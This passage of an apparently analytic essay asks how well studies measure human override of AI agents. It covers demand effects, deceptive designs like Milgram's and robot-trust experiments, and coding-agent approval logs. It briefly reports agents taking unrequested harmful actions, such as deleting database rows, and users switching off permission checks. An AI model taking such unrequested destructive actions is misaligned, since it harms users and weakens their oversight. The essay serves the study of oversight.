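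They could not eliminate or reverse any of the three expected differences, either with 236 students or with about 750 people on each of two online platforms, MTurk and Prolific. In the fourth comparison, where earlier research had found no difference, the same trick produced a false positive in both online samples but not among the students. These results give more reason to trust a finding that a warning increases overrides than to trust a finding of no difference or an exact override rate.

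In Winichakul and colleagues' study, the strong wording created a gap of only about 0.2 standard deviations on each online platform between people pushed toward higher responses and people pushed toward lower ones. The average gap in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments was 0.6. Winichakul and colleagues suggest that the pool of online workers may have changed, or that differences in design or quality control were responsible. If the same wording can have such different effects on similar people, the average effect in one set of tasks is a poor predictor of the effect in another.

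In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, the political scientists Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested whether survey experiments give different results when participants know the hypothesis. They repeated five well-known designs with more than 12,000 people. In one, people chose between two news stories from different outlets. Some first read that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their own political party, and others read the opposite prediction with an equally plausible reason. Mummolo and Peterson measured how much the treatment effect changed, which is closer to what most researchers worry about than a change in the average answer. Across the five designs, they found no sign that people who knew the hypothesis helped to confirm it.

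They also offered some people a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On MTurk, this increased the treatment effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about support for military action and by about five points in one about welfare. In samples from another survey company, even the bonus had no detectable effect.

*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent of these experiments. The researchers recruited 2,252 people on Prolific and registered their predictions in advance, expecting demand effects of 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. Participants divided a dollar with a stranger, decided whether a vet should quit a job that involves infecting animals for research, or did an exercise meant to change their attitudes to a group. In each experiment, some read that the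 researchers expected a higher response, some read that they expected a lower one, and some read neither.

In the three experiments combined, the upward message raised responses by 0.07 standard deviations and the downward message lowered them by 0.05. Neither change was statistically significant. Woodley and colleagues conclude that demand alone is unlikely to explain an effect larger than 0.20 standard deviations in studies like these.

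The vet decision most resembles an override because the answer is yes or no. The upward message multiplied the odds of quitting by 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.62. If half of the participants would have quit without a message, that interval covers anything from a 6-point drop in the share who quit to a 12-point rise. Demand of that size could account for all of a 5-point effect, but not a 30-point one.

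de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review this field and judge that demand has limited potential to distort results and that good design normally deals with it. They had said the same in a 2024 handbook chapter, *Experimenter Demand Effects*, so the judgement predates the publication of Woodley and colleagues' experiments, which support it.

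### Whether participants took in the message

Participants who don't read a statement of the hypothesis cannot act on it. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, raises this objection to Mummolo and Peterson's result, citing Sood's work on noise in online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson had partly anticipated it. About a third of participants given no information picked the right hypothesis from a list afterwards, and in their first survey an explicit statement raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points. They see inattention as one reason demand effects are small in surveys.

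That reason may not apply to an override study, where the participant's job is to pay attention. If a message influences only the people whose beliefs it changes, then

measured effect = share whose beliefs change × effect on those people

If a statement changes the beliefs of 19% of participants and makes those people 10 percentage points more likely to do what the researchers want, the measured effect across all participants is 1.9 points, which even a large survey could miss.

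Woodley and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this calculation. In their dictator game, 14% of people without a message thought the researchers expected generous giving, compared with 57% of those who read the upward message. Giving rose by 3.4 cents out of a dollar. Dividing by the 43-point change in beliefs gives about 8 cents for each person whose belief changed, with a confidence interval from about −2.5 to 18 cents. The upper end is nearly three quarters of a standard deviation. So the message had little effect on the group as a whole, but it could have had a considerable effect on the people whose beliefs it changed. The calculation is crude because it ignores people who already suspected the hypothesis and became surer of it.

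The downward message was an even weaker test because it could not change many minds. Only 14% of people expected a generous result to begin with, and the message reduced that share to 7%.

De Quidt and colleagues found some support for the inattention explanation. In a sample representative of the US population, about 65% of people failed a test of whether they read instructions carefully, and those who passed responded significantly more to the demand messages. On MTurk, only 10% failed, too few for a clear comparison. But inattention cannot be the whole explanation, because MTurk participants and the representative sample responded about equally to the demand messages on average.

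### A small average with a wide spread

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, by Coles and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence that demand effects can be large. It combines 252 effects from 52 studies. On average, explicit demand cues, which tell participants the hypothesis, moved responses 0.21 standard deviations towards it. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −0.46 to 0.89, so these cues can move responses strongly towards the hypothesis in some studies and away from it in others.

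It helps to translate these figures into override rates. Woodley and colleagues use a standard conversion for yes-or-no outcomes, in which

ln(odds ratio) ≈ 1.81 × effect in standard deviations

Applied to an override rate of 20%, it gives:

| Size of the shift | Standard deviations | A rate of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between opposite messages, weak wording | 0.13 | 24% |
| Average in the meta-analysis | 0.21 | 27% |
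| Average gap between opposite messages, strong wording | 0.60 | 43% |
| Top of the prediction interval | 0.89 | 56% |
| Bottom of the prediction interval | −0.46 | 10% |

The average demand effect is reassuring about the literature as a whole, but much less so about any one experiment. A researcher who assumes an average effect would not worry much about a rate of 20%, but one who doesn't know where her study falls in the prediction interval has to allow for a shift to anywhere between 10% and 56%.

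### Why the results differ

Demand effects seem to depend on where a study takes place. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis tested students in person, and Woodley and colleagues report that its demand effects were smaller online. This may be because an online participant only reads a sentence from strangers, while a laboratory participant may have to disappoint someone in the same room. The participants in *The good-subject effect* tended to confirm the hypothesis, and they had heard it in person from an accomplice. The students in Winichakul and colleagues' "laboratory" group also took part online, with recorded instructions, so their small response is weak evidence about face-to-face sessions. Most of the robot experiments had an experimenter nearby, so small online effects may understate the demand effects in them.

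Much less evidence comes from settings other than laboratories and online surveys. McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton (2012), in *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, found only seven relevant studies, one of them an experiment. In a furniture factory, productivity rose briefly after workers learned that they were part of a study. In an institution for young offenders, three of four types of behaviour changed when researchers announced that they were observing, and two of the changes partly lasted after the researchers said they had finished. In two trials about healthy eating, students who had worked out the aim reported much the same diets as students who had not. The factory and institution studies tested the effect of knowing that one is being studied, not of knowing the hypothesis, and McCambridge and colleagues consider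 the evidence too weak and varied for firm conclusions. It does at least suggest that people supervising an AI system at work could behave differently during an announced trial.

People will presumably do less to please a researcher when it takes money or effort. In the key-pressing task, the strong wording had about 3.5 times as much effect on people who earned nothing extra for their effort as on people who did. De Quidt and colleagues estimate that, for the average person, pleasing the researchers was worth about 0.2 cents per 100 points, a fifth of the extra pay. However, in the tasks where they compared real with imaginary money, people responded to the messages about equally. The real stakes were small, so the comparison does not show what would happen if a wrong decision were expensive. In most override experiments, participants give up almost no money or effort by pressing a button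 or leaving it alone, so a wish to please could easily influence their choice.

Some behaviour is also easier to adjust than other behaviour. Mummolo and Peterson think their respondents were mostly unable to give researchers the result they wanted, since even a cash bonus for doing so often failed to produce it. To increase a treatment effect, a respondent has to understand the hypothesis, work out which version of the survey she has, and choose her answer accordingly. Someone who thinks the researchers want the AI stopped only has to stop it, so demand should affect people's readiness to override an AI more than their ability to spot its faults. Even so, Iarygina and colleagues warn that researchers who measure performance often don't control for demand because they expect it to affect mainly what people say about their experience.

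The hardest disagreement to settle is whether telling participants the hypothesis works like a stronger hint. De Quidt and colleagues assume it does, which would make the effect of an explicit message an upper limit on the effect of ordinary cues. But Orne thought that people who become fully aware of what a researcher expects may resist it in order to be honest. A participant who would unconsciously follow a hint might therefore ignore an open request. She would be counted among the 30% who did not move in de Quidt and colleagues' test, not among the few who defied the request, so the low rate of defiance does not rule this out. If many participants are like her, the bounds are too narrow.

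Open statements can backfire. Woodley and colleagues describe a study by Seetahul and Greitemeyer in which habitual players of violent video games, who had a reputation to defend, played down their aggression when they believed researchers were trying to link it to the games. People who build AI agents or use them every day might similarly defend the technology if they thought a study was meant to show that it is dangerous.

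Mummolo and Peterson tested the effect of hints that people pick up for themselves. They identified respondents who had correctly guessed one experiment's hypothesis without help and looked at how they behaved in the next experiment. The treatment effect was 6 points larger among these respondents, with a standard error of 4 points, so the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real and entirely due to demand, it would inflate the overall effect from about 18 points to 21. This is some of the best evidence that cues people infer have little more effect than cues they are told, although it comes from surveys in which respondents did not meet the researchers in person.

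### Applying the results to overrides

An average demand effect would leave most of the 28-point gap in Horstmann and colleagues' robot experiment unexplained. An effect closer to the top of the prediction interval could explain much more of it, and the effect may be larger than average here because a student alone with a pleading robot is in a stranger and more suggestive situation than someone filling in a survey. The measurements make it unlikely that demand alone explains the gap, but they don't show how much of it is due to sympathy.

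A similar check applies to Anthropic's finding that 13.6% of paid testers refused a dangerous command. If testers who did not know what the researchers wanted would have refused half of the time, then by the same conversion the study's cues must have lowered the rate by about one standard deviation, which is more than the 0.89 at the top of the prediction interval. If they would have refused 25% of the time, a shift of 0.4 would be enough, and several experiments have found effects that large. Demand could therefore have noticeably lowered a refusal rate that was already poor, but it probably did not make good supervision look bad.

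This calculation covers only what participants thought the researchers wanted. It leaves out any belief that the test environment was safe, which experiments that announce a hypothesis do not measure. Small demand effects in surveys and money games therefore do not rule out the possibility that participants leave a faulty AI running because they think doing so is harmless.

Demand messages would also be harder to interpret in an override study than in a dictator game. De Quidt and colleagues' method requires that the message change only what participants think the researchers want. In a dictator game, telling someone that researchers expect her to give more money reveals nothing about the money. But a supervisor who reads that the researchers expect more overrides than usual may reasonably conclude that the AI makes more mistakes than usual and watch it more closely, even if she does not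 care what the researchers want. The bounds would then include her response to that information as well as any wish to please, so they could be wide even if the demand effect were zero.

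## Deception and whether participants believe it

Researchers often deceive participants to keep them from guessing what a study is about, or from assuming that nothing in it can cause harm. Deception helps only if participants believe it, and it is hard to find out whether they do.

### What researchers use deception for

A researcher running the refund study might deceive the supervisor in three ways. The researcher could hide the interest in overrides with a cover story, such as that the study is about customer service. In Wizard of Oz control, a hidden operator runs the agent so that it seems autonomous. The researcher could also plant a surprise fault that the supervisor takes for a real malfunction, so that customers' money seems to be at stake.

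A participant can see through one part of the deception and still believe the others. If she decides that the customers are invented, she may let the double refunds continue because nobody will lose money. If she suspects that a researcher is typing the agent's replies, stopping the agent would mean overruling someone who presumably knows what he is doing. Either suspicion would probably lower the override rate. But if she guesses that the study is about overrides, she will probably look harder for something to stop, which would raise the rate. Asking her at the end whether she "believed the study" would not reveal which of these she had suspected.

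Researchers simulate AI mainly to control its mistakes. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which a "simulated AI" helped people choose which ingredients to replace in a meal. The researchers used a simulation instead of training a model so that they could decide which errors it made and how often, and they made it right 75% of the time. A real AI might make no suitable error in an hour, or a different one for each participant. But Collins notes that results from a simulated AI apply to real ones only if participants believed the AI was real and the simulation produced the same behaviour as a real system would. Researchers rarely test either assumption.

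Withholding the purpose of a study is different from stating falsehoods about it. Horstmann and colleagues falsely told participants that the experimenter could not see or hear them. Anthropic's vendor did not tell the 1,053 paid testers which behaviour it was studying, but the altered prompt also gave them false information about the command they were approving. Some cases are harder to classify. In a 2019 study cited by Collins, Logg and colleagues told people that an algorithm had estimated a stranger's weight. The algorithm had averaged other people's guesses, so the statement was technically true, but Collins doubts that it avoided deception because most people would imagine something more sophisticated.

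### Milgram's obedience experiments

The best-known dispute about whether participants believed a deception concerns the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in 1961 and 1962. These experiments resemble override studies because participants could stop an apparently harmful procedure only by defying the person in charge.

Milgram told each participant that the study was about punishment and learning. In a rigged draw, the participant always became the "teacher" and an actor became the "learner", whom the experimenter strapped into a chair in another room. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches on a machine labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The learner received no shocks, but each teacher felt a real 45-volt shock beforehand. If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him on, ending if necessary with "You have no other choice,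 you must go on." In the version that Milgram described in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

*The Obedience Experiments*, a chapter on Milgram's research and its critics, lists the results of this and later versions, including these:

| Version | Continued to 450 volts (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, pounds on the wall | 26 |
| Learner in another room, protests aloud | 25 |
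| Learner in the same room | 16 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 9 |
| Office building in another town instead of Yale | 19 |

Orne and Holland (1968), in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, argued that participants in Milgram's obedience experiments had good reason to doubt what they saw. The experimenter could easily have read out the questions and pressed the switches himself, so he had no clear need for a teacher. He had also presented the experiment as a simple study of memory, yet he sat calmly while a man screamed. Participants know that scientists do not let volunteers die in such studies, so his calm implied that nobody was in danger. Orne and Holland compared the teacher to a theatre-goer whom a magician asks to release a guillotine blade above another volunteer. She may laugh nervously, but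 she releases the blade because she knows that the volunteer will not be hurt.

Milgram thought people obeyed less when the learner was nearby because they found it harder to put his suffering out of their minds. Orne and Holland thought good acting at close range made the suffering more believable, and that the experimenter's calm was less reassuring in a rented office than at Yale. The obedience rates fit both accounts, so which one is right depends on what participants believed.

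### What Milgram's participants believed

Holland repeated Milgram's obedience experiment for his doctorate, taking great care over the deception. When he questioned participants closely afterwards, three quarters said they had not really believed it. He told a second group in advance that something about the study would be "fishy", and a third that the shocks were only a tenth as strong as the labels indicated. Neither group's obedience differed significantly from the ordinary participants', and an experimenter who did not know the group assignments could not tell the groups apart. Orne and Holland concluded that Milgram's participants could have behaved as they did, and looked as anxious, even if they had seen through the deception.

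The anxiety is weaker evidence than it seems. Holland had asked the "fishy" group to act like ordinary participants, so it is not surprising that they did. The group who expected weaker shocks had reason to be uncomfortable, since a tenth of 450 volts is still 45 volts. That was the strength of Milgram's sample shock, which Orne and Holland themselves call extremely uncomfortable.

In a 1972 reply, Milgram reported that 80.1% of participants had said they believed the shocks were "fully" or "probably" real, according to Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*. This figure includes participants who were not sure. The historian Gina Perry, who went through Milgram's archive, estimates that only about half believed the shocks were real, Gizmodo reports.

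Perry and three colleagues later analysed 656 questionnaires from the archive. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that 56% of these participants had defied the experimenter at some point, and that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to do so. Milgram had already reported that most participants disobeyed, although Perry presents the defiant majority as contradicting him. In the versions published in Milgram's 1974 book, 265 of 636 participants obeyed and 58% did not, but he had designed several of those versions to reduce obedience.

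The link between belief and defiance is more important for override studies. If b is the share of participants who believe the deception, then

overall rate = b × rate among believers + (1 − b) × rate among doubters

Suppose that half the participants believed the harm was real, as Perry estimates, and that "two and a half times" compares the percentages of believers and doubters who defied the experimenter. An overall rate of 56% then means that 80% of believers and 32% of doubters did so. If "two and a half times" compares odds instead, the rates are about 67% and 45%. In either case, a researcher who ignored belief would underestimate how often people refuse when they think the harm is real.

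Holland's finding that a warning made no significant difference doesn't necessarily contradict this. If three quarters of his ordinary participants already had doubts, the warning could change the minds of only the remaining quarter. Even if the obedience rates of believers and doubters differed by 48 points, the warning would have changed the overall rate by only about 12 points, which a small experiment could easily miss.

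Whether belief caused the defiance is less certain. Someone who had continued to 450 volts had a strong reason to say later that he had never been fooled, because otherwise he would have to admit that he had been willing to torture a man. Memories recorded sooner might be more reliable. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*, describes a study by Hollander and Turowetz of 91 interviews held immediately after the sessions. Of the 46 obedient participants, 72% said at least once that the learner had not really been harmed. Fewer than a quarter mentioned the importance of the experiment, which does not fit the theory of engaged followership well. But these participants were talking to the man who had just given them the orders, and they had as much reason to excuse themselves as anyone filling in a questionnaire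 later.

In the interviews, participants also described two different kinds of reassurance. One supposed that somebody had let the learner out. Another said, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me." The second man may have believed that the shocks were real but trusted the experimenter to keep them safe. A researcher can therefore convince people that a machine is real without convincing them that it is dangerous. Similarly, a participant supervising an AI agent that issues refunds may be sure that the agent is autonomous and the customers exist, but assume that someone will reverse the extra payments later.

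Russell defends Milgram with an argument he developed with Gregory. Participants could not see through the wall, so even the suspicious ones could not be certain that the learner was unharmed. By continuing, they risked harming him. In a version where participants brought a friend to be the learner, one man told the experimenter that he did not believe the shocks were real, but refused to continue because "I can't take that chance." Only 15% of participants in that version went to the end.

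This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that suspicion excuses the obedient participants. It is less useful for predicting behaviour. Let q be the probability that a participant gives to the harm being real, H the harm, and C the cost to her of defying the researcher. A participant who simply weighs one against the other will stop when

q × H > C

Suppose the refund agent is about to overpay by $200, and the embarrassment of stopping it would bother the supervisor as much as losing $50 of the shop's money. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the money is real (q = 0.1), the expected loss is $20, which is less than $50, so she leaves the agent running. At work, where q is close to 1, she would stop it. Her choice in the laboratory may show that she is careless with other people's money when she doubts the loss is real, but it does not show what she would do if she believed it was.

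Disbelief probably cannot explain all of the obedience in Milgram-style experiments. Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, recruited 40 people in Poland through a newspaper, excluding students and anyone who seemed to have heard of Milgram. For ethical reasons, the experiment ended at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts. Thirty-five people pressed all ten switches, and at the debriefing none of the 40 expressed doubt that the shocks were real. Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, also argue that disbelief cannot easily account for what people did in Milgram's experiments and their many replications.

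However, Grzyb and Doliński told half of their participants that they would later swap places with the learner. Eighteen of those 20 pressed every switch, compared with 17 of the 20 who expected no swap. People who thought they were badly hurting the learner would presumably have worried about him shocking them in turn. The participants may have believed the shocks were real but trusted the professor to keep them bearable. The question at the debriefing would not have revealed this.

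### A robot guide in a staged fire

Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech used all three forms of deception in an experiment published in 2016. Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) describes how 42 volunteers, mostly students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they were to complete a survey about robots and read a magazine article. They did not know the experiment's real purpose or that a hidden researcher was controlling the robot. For some, the robot first entered the wrong room and drove in circles, while for others it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down.

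While the volunteers were in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), Robinette had expected that people who had seen the robot fail on the way to the room would ignore it, but they followed it.

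The researchers considered explanations other than a dangerous degree of trust in the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that participants may have known they were in no real danger, been polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Any who trusted the university to keep them safe were right to do so, since its Fire Safety Office supported the research, according to Georgia Tech.

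Trust in the university could affect behaviour in two ways. A volunteer who thinks the fire is staged has no reason to choose the quickest way out, so her choice is almost no evidence of what she would do in a real fire. Another may believe the fire is real and follow the robot because she assumes a university would not put a useless one in charge of evacuations. People could easily reason the same way about their employer or landlord in a real building. To distinguish these two effects, researchers would need to know what each person thought about the fire as well as about the robot.

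The researchers' main check was to vary when the robot failed. Only errors during the emergency itself dissuaded people from following it. This is some evidence that people were judging the robot, since a general confidence that the university would protect them should not depend on when the robot failed. But a volunteer who wanted to complete the experiment might also have taken a failure during the emergency as a sign that the robot's part in it was over. Even after such errors, some people followed the robot's directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Few people would seem likely to do that if they thought the building was on fire, though smoke and an alarm can make people act strangely. Robinette said it was not clear why they did it.

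### An openly simulated drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, avoided the problem of a fake emergency by telling participants they were in a simulation. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot randomly disagreed with their first answer half of the time.

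When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment, with 135 students in a laboratory, and in 67.3% of cases in the second, with 423 people online. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their answer. In the laboratory, participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy was 53.8% after the robot disagreed.

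Holbrook and colleagues needed participants to take the simulation seriously, but not to believe that a missile would kill anyone, so the results do not depend on a successful deception. They showed participants pictures of children and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and participants said afterwards that they had taken the task seriously. Online, however, the researchers excluded anyone who said otherwise, so that sample's answers are hardly evidence. Participants' behaviour is better evidence. They were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which suggests that they were reluctant to kill even in a simulation, although a participant who wanted to seem humane would do the same.

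The experiments still contained a falsehood. The robot told participants that its programming allowed it to process images of this kind, but that it could make mistakes. It had no such ability, and its advice was random. This makes it harder to call their deference excessive. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time and thinks the robot is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the chance that she is the one who is right is

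(0.72 × 0.20) / (0.72 × 0.20 + 0.28 × 0.80) ≈ 39%

so she should change her answer. Online participants did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves, at 3.78 on a five-point scale compared with 2.85. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty. But a robot that was right 80% of the time would have disagreed with her in about 4.4 of the 12 rounds, and this one disagreed in 6. With no feedback on who was right, few people could have noticed the difference.

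Participants who thought the robot was more intelligent changed their answers more often, which is better explained by trust in its ability than by politeness. But they rated it after the task, so some may have rated it highly to justify having listened to it. The result may also be specific to perceptual judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers on ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned whether a machine could understand morality, and none said they had followed the AI blindly. Few people would describe themselves that way, but it is also reasonable to trust a camera more on what was in a photograph than on whether an attack is justified.

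The drone experiments are therefore fairly clear evidence that people who are unsure of themselves defer to a machine they believe is competent. The experiments are less informative about the refund supervisor, who can see that the agent has paid a customer twice.

### Objections to deceiving participants

Experimental economists mostly refuse to lie to participants. Collins quotes the economist Andreas Ortmann, who calls deception "in the form of acts of commission" effectively banned in their laboratories. Economists may still withhold a study's purpose, since the rule concerns false statements. They avoid lying partly because one researcher's lie affects everyone else's experiments. Participants who learn in a debriefing that an AI was fake may doubt the next one, and on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk many people take part in studies all day. Participants who have stopped believing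 researchers may also doubt that they will be paid a promised bonus, in which case the bonus won't motivate them.

Milgram also worried about suspicion. He feared that word would spread through New Haven that the shocks were fake, so he deceived participants again before they left. According to Russell, about 600 participants heard that the labels on the machine referred to small animals and that the learner had been in less pain than he seemed, and they left believing that they had given real shocks. One later checked the obituaries to see whether the learner had died.

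Suspicion can bias results in either direction. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which actors gave obviously wrong answers to simple questions, participants who suspected a trick were less likely to go along with the group. In Milgram's obedience experiments, participants who doubted that the shocks were real were more likely to obey. So if a third of the participants in an AI study suspected that the AI's errors were deliberate, the researcher cannot assume that the true override rate is higher than the measured one. Some of those participants may have let the errors stand because they thought them harmless, while others may have rejected everything the AI suggested because they expected a trap.

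Asking participants about suspicion is an imperfect remedy. Orne's "pact of ignorance" gives both participants and experimenters a reason not to mention doubts, but a direct question such as "Did you suspect that the malfunction was staged?" suggests to participants that it may have been. Those who have just ignored the malfunction also look better if they answer "yes". In the Milgram-type experiments, estimates of disbelief range from none of the 40 people in Poland to three quarters of Holland's participants. Those studies differed in many ways, but some of the range probably comes from how hard the interviewers pressed.

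Researchers who use deception can reasonably defend it. A serious fault may be too rare to wait for and too dangerous to cause, and warning participants that one is coming would change how they watch for it. Screening can remove participants who know the trick, as Grzyb and Doliński did, although those who remain may be unusually trusting. Researchers can also avoid much of the lying. Collins notes that language models have made it easier to build a working AI for an experiment, but that researchers give up some control over its errors. They can recover part of that control by choosing tasks on which a real system is known to fail, as Marcoccia and colleagues did with their film questions. They still can't tell participants that the advice is bad, but they don't have to invent it.

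Deception about harm is the hardest to replace. In an undated note that Russell quotes, Milgram imagined an experiment without it, in which a volunteer would accept perhaps $100 to receive real shocks of up to 450 volts and could try anything he liked to have them stopped. Milgram guessed that the results would be much the same. Ethics committees would probably not allow anyone to test this.

### Ethical limits

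The psychologist Diana Baumrind objected in 1964 that the stress Milgram caused participants was unjustified. She wanted such experiments to go ahead only if participants knew the dangers and the researchers had shown that they could undo any distress. Milgram had described one participant as a "twitching, stuttering wreck". He did no medical screening, and one man later wrote to tell him of a mild heart attack he had had since taking part. Herbert Kelman, another psychologist, questioned whether researchers may teach participants disturbing things about themselves that the participants had not come to learn.

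Russell points out that easing either the ethical or the methodological problem worsens the other. The more convincing Milgram made the learner's suffering, the more distress he caused participants, and that distress was also his best evidence that they were convinced. Grzyb and Doliński reduced the harm by stopping at 150 volts and telling participants that they could leave at any time and keep their payment. As a result, their 87.5% obedience rate is not comparable with Milgram's 65%, which counted only people who continued through another 20 switches.

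Most override studies can cause much less distress. A supervisor who thinks she has let an agent overpay some customers will recover quickly once researchers explain the deception, but she may not if she thinks she has let it delete a hospital's records. People running from a staged fire can also fall down the stairs. Researchers can therefore easily make small losses believable, but they have to soften the large ones, where human oversight matters most, or tell participants that they are simulated.

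Participants also know about these limits. Orne and Holland called this an inevitable paradox, because participants can infer from an experimenter's request to do something harmful that no harm will follow. Better acting or a more realistic control panel cannot entirely overcome that reassurance, because participants are right about how universities behave. Orne and Holland concluded that some questions require experiments that people do not recognise as experiments. Such experiments would remove the reassurance, but the people studied would not have agreed to take part.

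## How override behaviour in the field compares with the laboratory

People who supervise AI systems in their own work have no researcher to please, and many of them leave a record of what they approved and what they stopped. These records rarely show how much of a laboratory result comes from participants cooperating with the researcher, because they include what people clicked but not which proposals were faulty, and because people at work often choose what to supervise and how closely.

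### Approvals in a coding agent's logs

Some of the largest records come from Claude Code, the coding agent in Anthropic's study of paid testers. Anthropic reports that users doing their own work approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The approvals therefore can't come from a general habit of agreeing with the agent.

Even if users read every plan and permission prompt, they would refuse prompts less often than plans, partly because they care more about plans. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which command to run. Someone who has left the choice of commands to the agent has little reason to refuse one. Some users surely also approve prompts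 by reflex, and Anthropic thinks many do.

A plan also contains many choices, and an objection to any of them is enough to send it back. If a plan contains 16 choices and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the chance that she rejects the plan is

1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 39%

Sixteen is only a convenient number, but it shows that the same readiness to object could produce both of Anthropic's figures.

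Most prompts are probably harmless too. Claude Code's default settings required approval for every file the agent wrote and every command it ran, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Approving 97% of these requests may therefore be about right.

It is tempting to set the 3% of prompts that users reject at work beside the 13.6% of testers who refused a dangerous command, and to conclude that people are over four times as vigilant in a study. But the 3% is a rejection rate, calculated over all prompts, and the 13.6% is a detection rate, calculated over dangerous ones. Take 10,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous, and a user who turns down 3% of the safe ones because she wants something done differently:

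| Dangerous commands she refuses | Detection rate | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 3.01% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 3.10% |

Catching all ten dangerous commands instead of one raises her rejection rate by 0.09 percentage points, and a company that rounds to whole numbers would report 3% in both cases.

The refusals in the logs also can't mostly be responses to dangerous commands. If users caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6% and refused nothing else, a 3% rejection rate would mean that 22% of all prompts were dangerous (0.03 / 0.136), and people would not keep using such an agent.

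Anthropic also has some evidence about dangers that users missed. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. People therefore let damaging commands through even when their own projects are at stake, not only in a test environment where nothing can go wrong.

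How often they do so is unknown. The 6.3% applies only to sessions that already looked suspicious, and calculating a detection rate would also require counting the damaging commands that users refused. The comparable figure was 2.4% for sessions in which software reviewed the commands, but users had chosen their type of review, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Users choose their settings and their tasks

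In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. They stopped it partway through about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user.)

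Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, a laboratory study that counts only responses to prompts would miss much of how experienced users supervise.

However, interruptions are weak evidence that users are vigilant. Anthropic had a model sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of cases, users wanted to correct the agent or give it technical context. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14%, users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Preventing harm was not among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

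The rise with experience may not reflect a change in anybody's behaviour either. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the analysis the following February, so a user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. Few people use a coding agent that heavily, and those who do may have been relaxed about approvals from the start. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always let the agent run freely and the other 80 never do. If 16 of the 20 and 24 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the share who let it run freely rises from 20% of new users to 40% of experienced ones, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Anthropic also notes that the default settings made new users approve each action, and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention.

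In a laboratory, the researcher decides whether participants see a prompt, but at work users can remove it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to approve almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

This is a reason to think the testers' 13.6% is too high for ordinary use. If users at work were as attentive as the testers but saw no prompt in a quarter of sessions, they would catch about 10% of dangerous commands (0.75 × 13.6%). This holds only if dangerous commands are equally common with and without prompts. Dangerous commands run without prompts may do less damage, since Anthropic advises people to skip the prompts only in isolated environments. The testers may also have been less careful because the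 stakes were low, so 13.6% could be either too high or too low for ordinary use.

Overrides can also fall because the AI has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct, rather than because they had become complacent.

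### A dangerous order on a real ward

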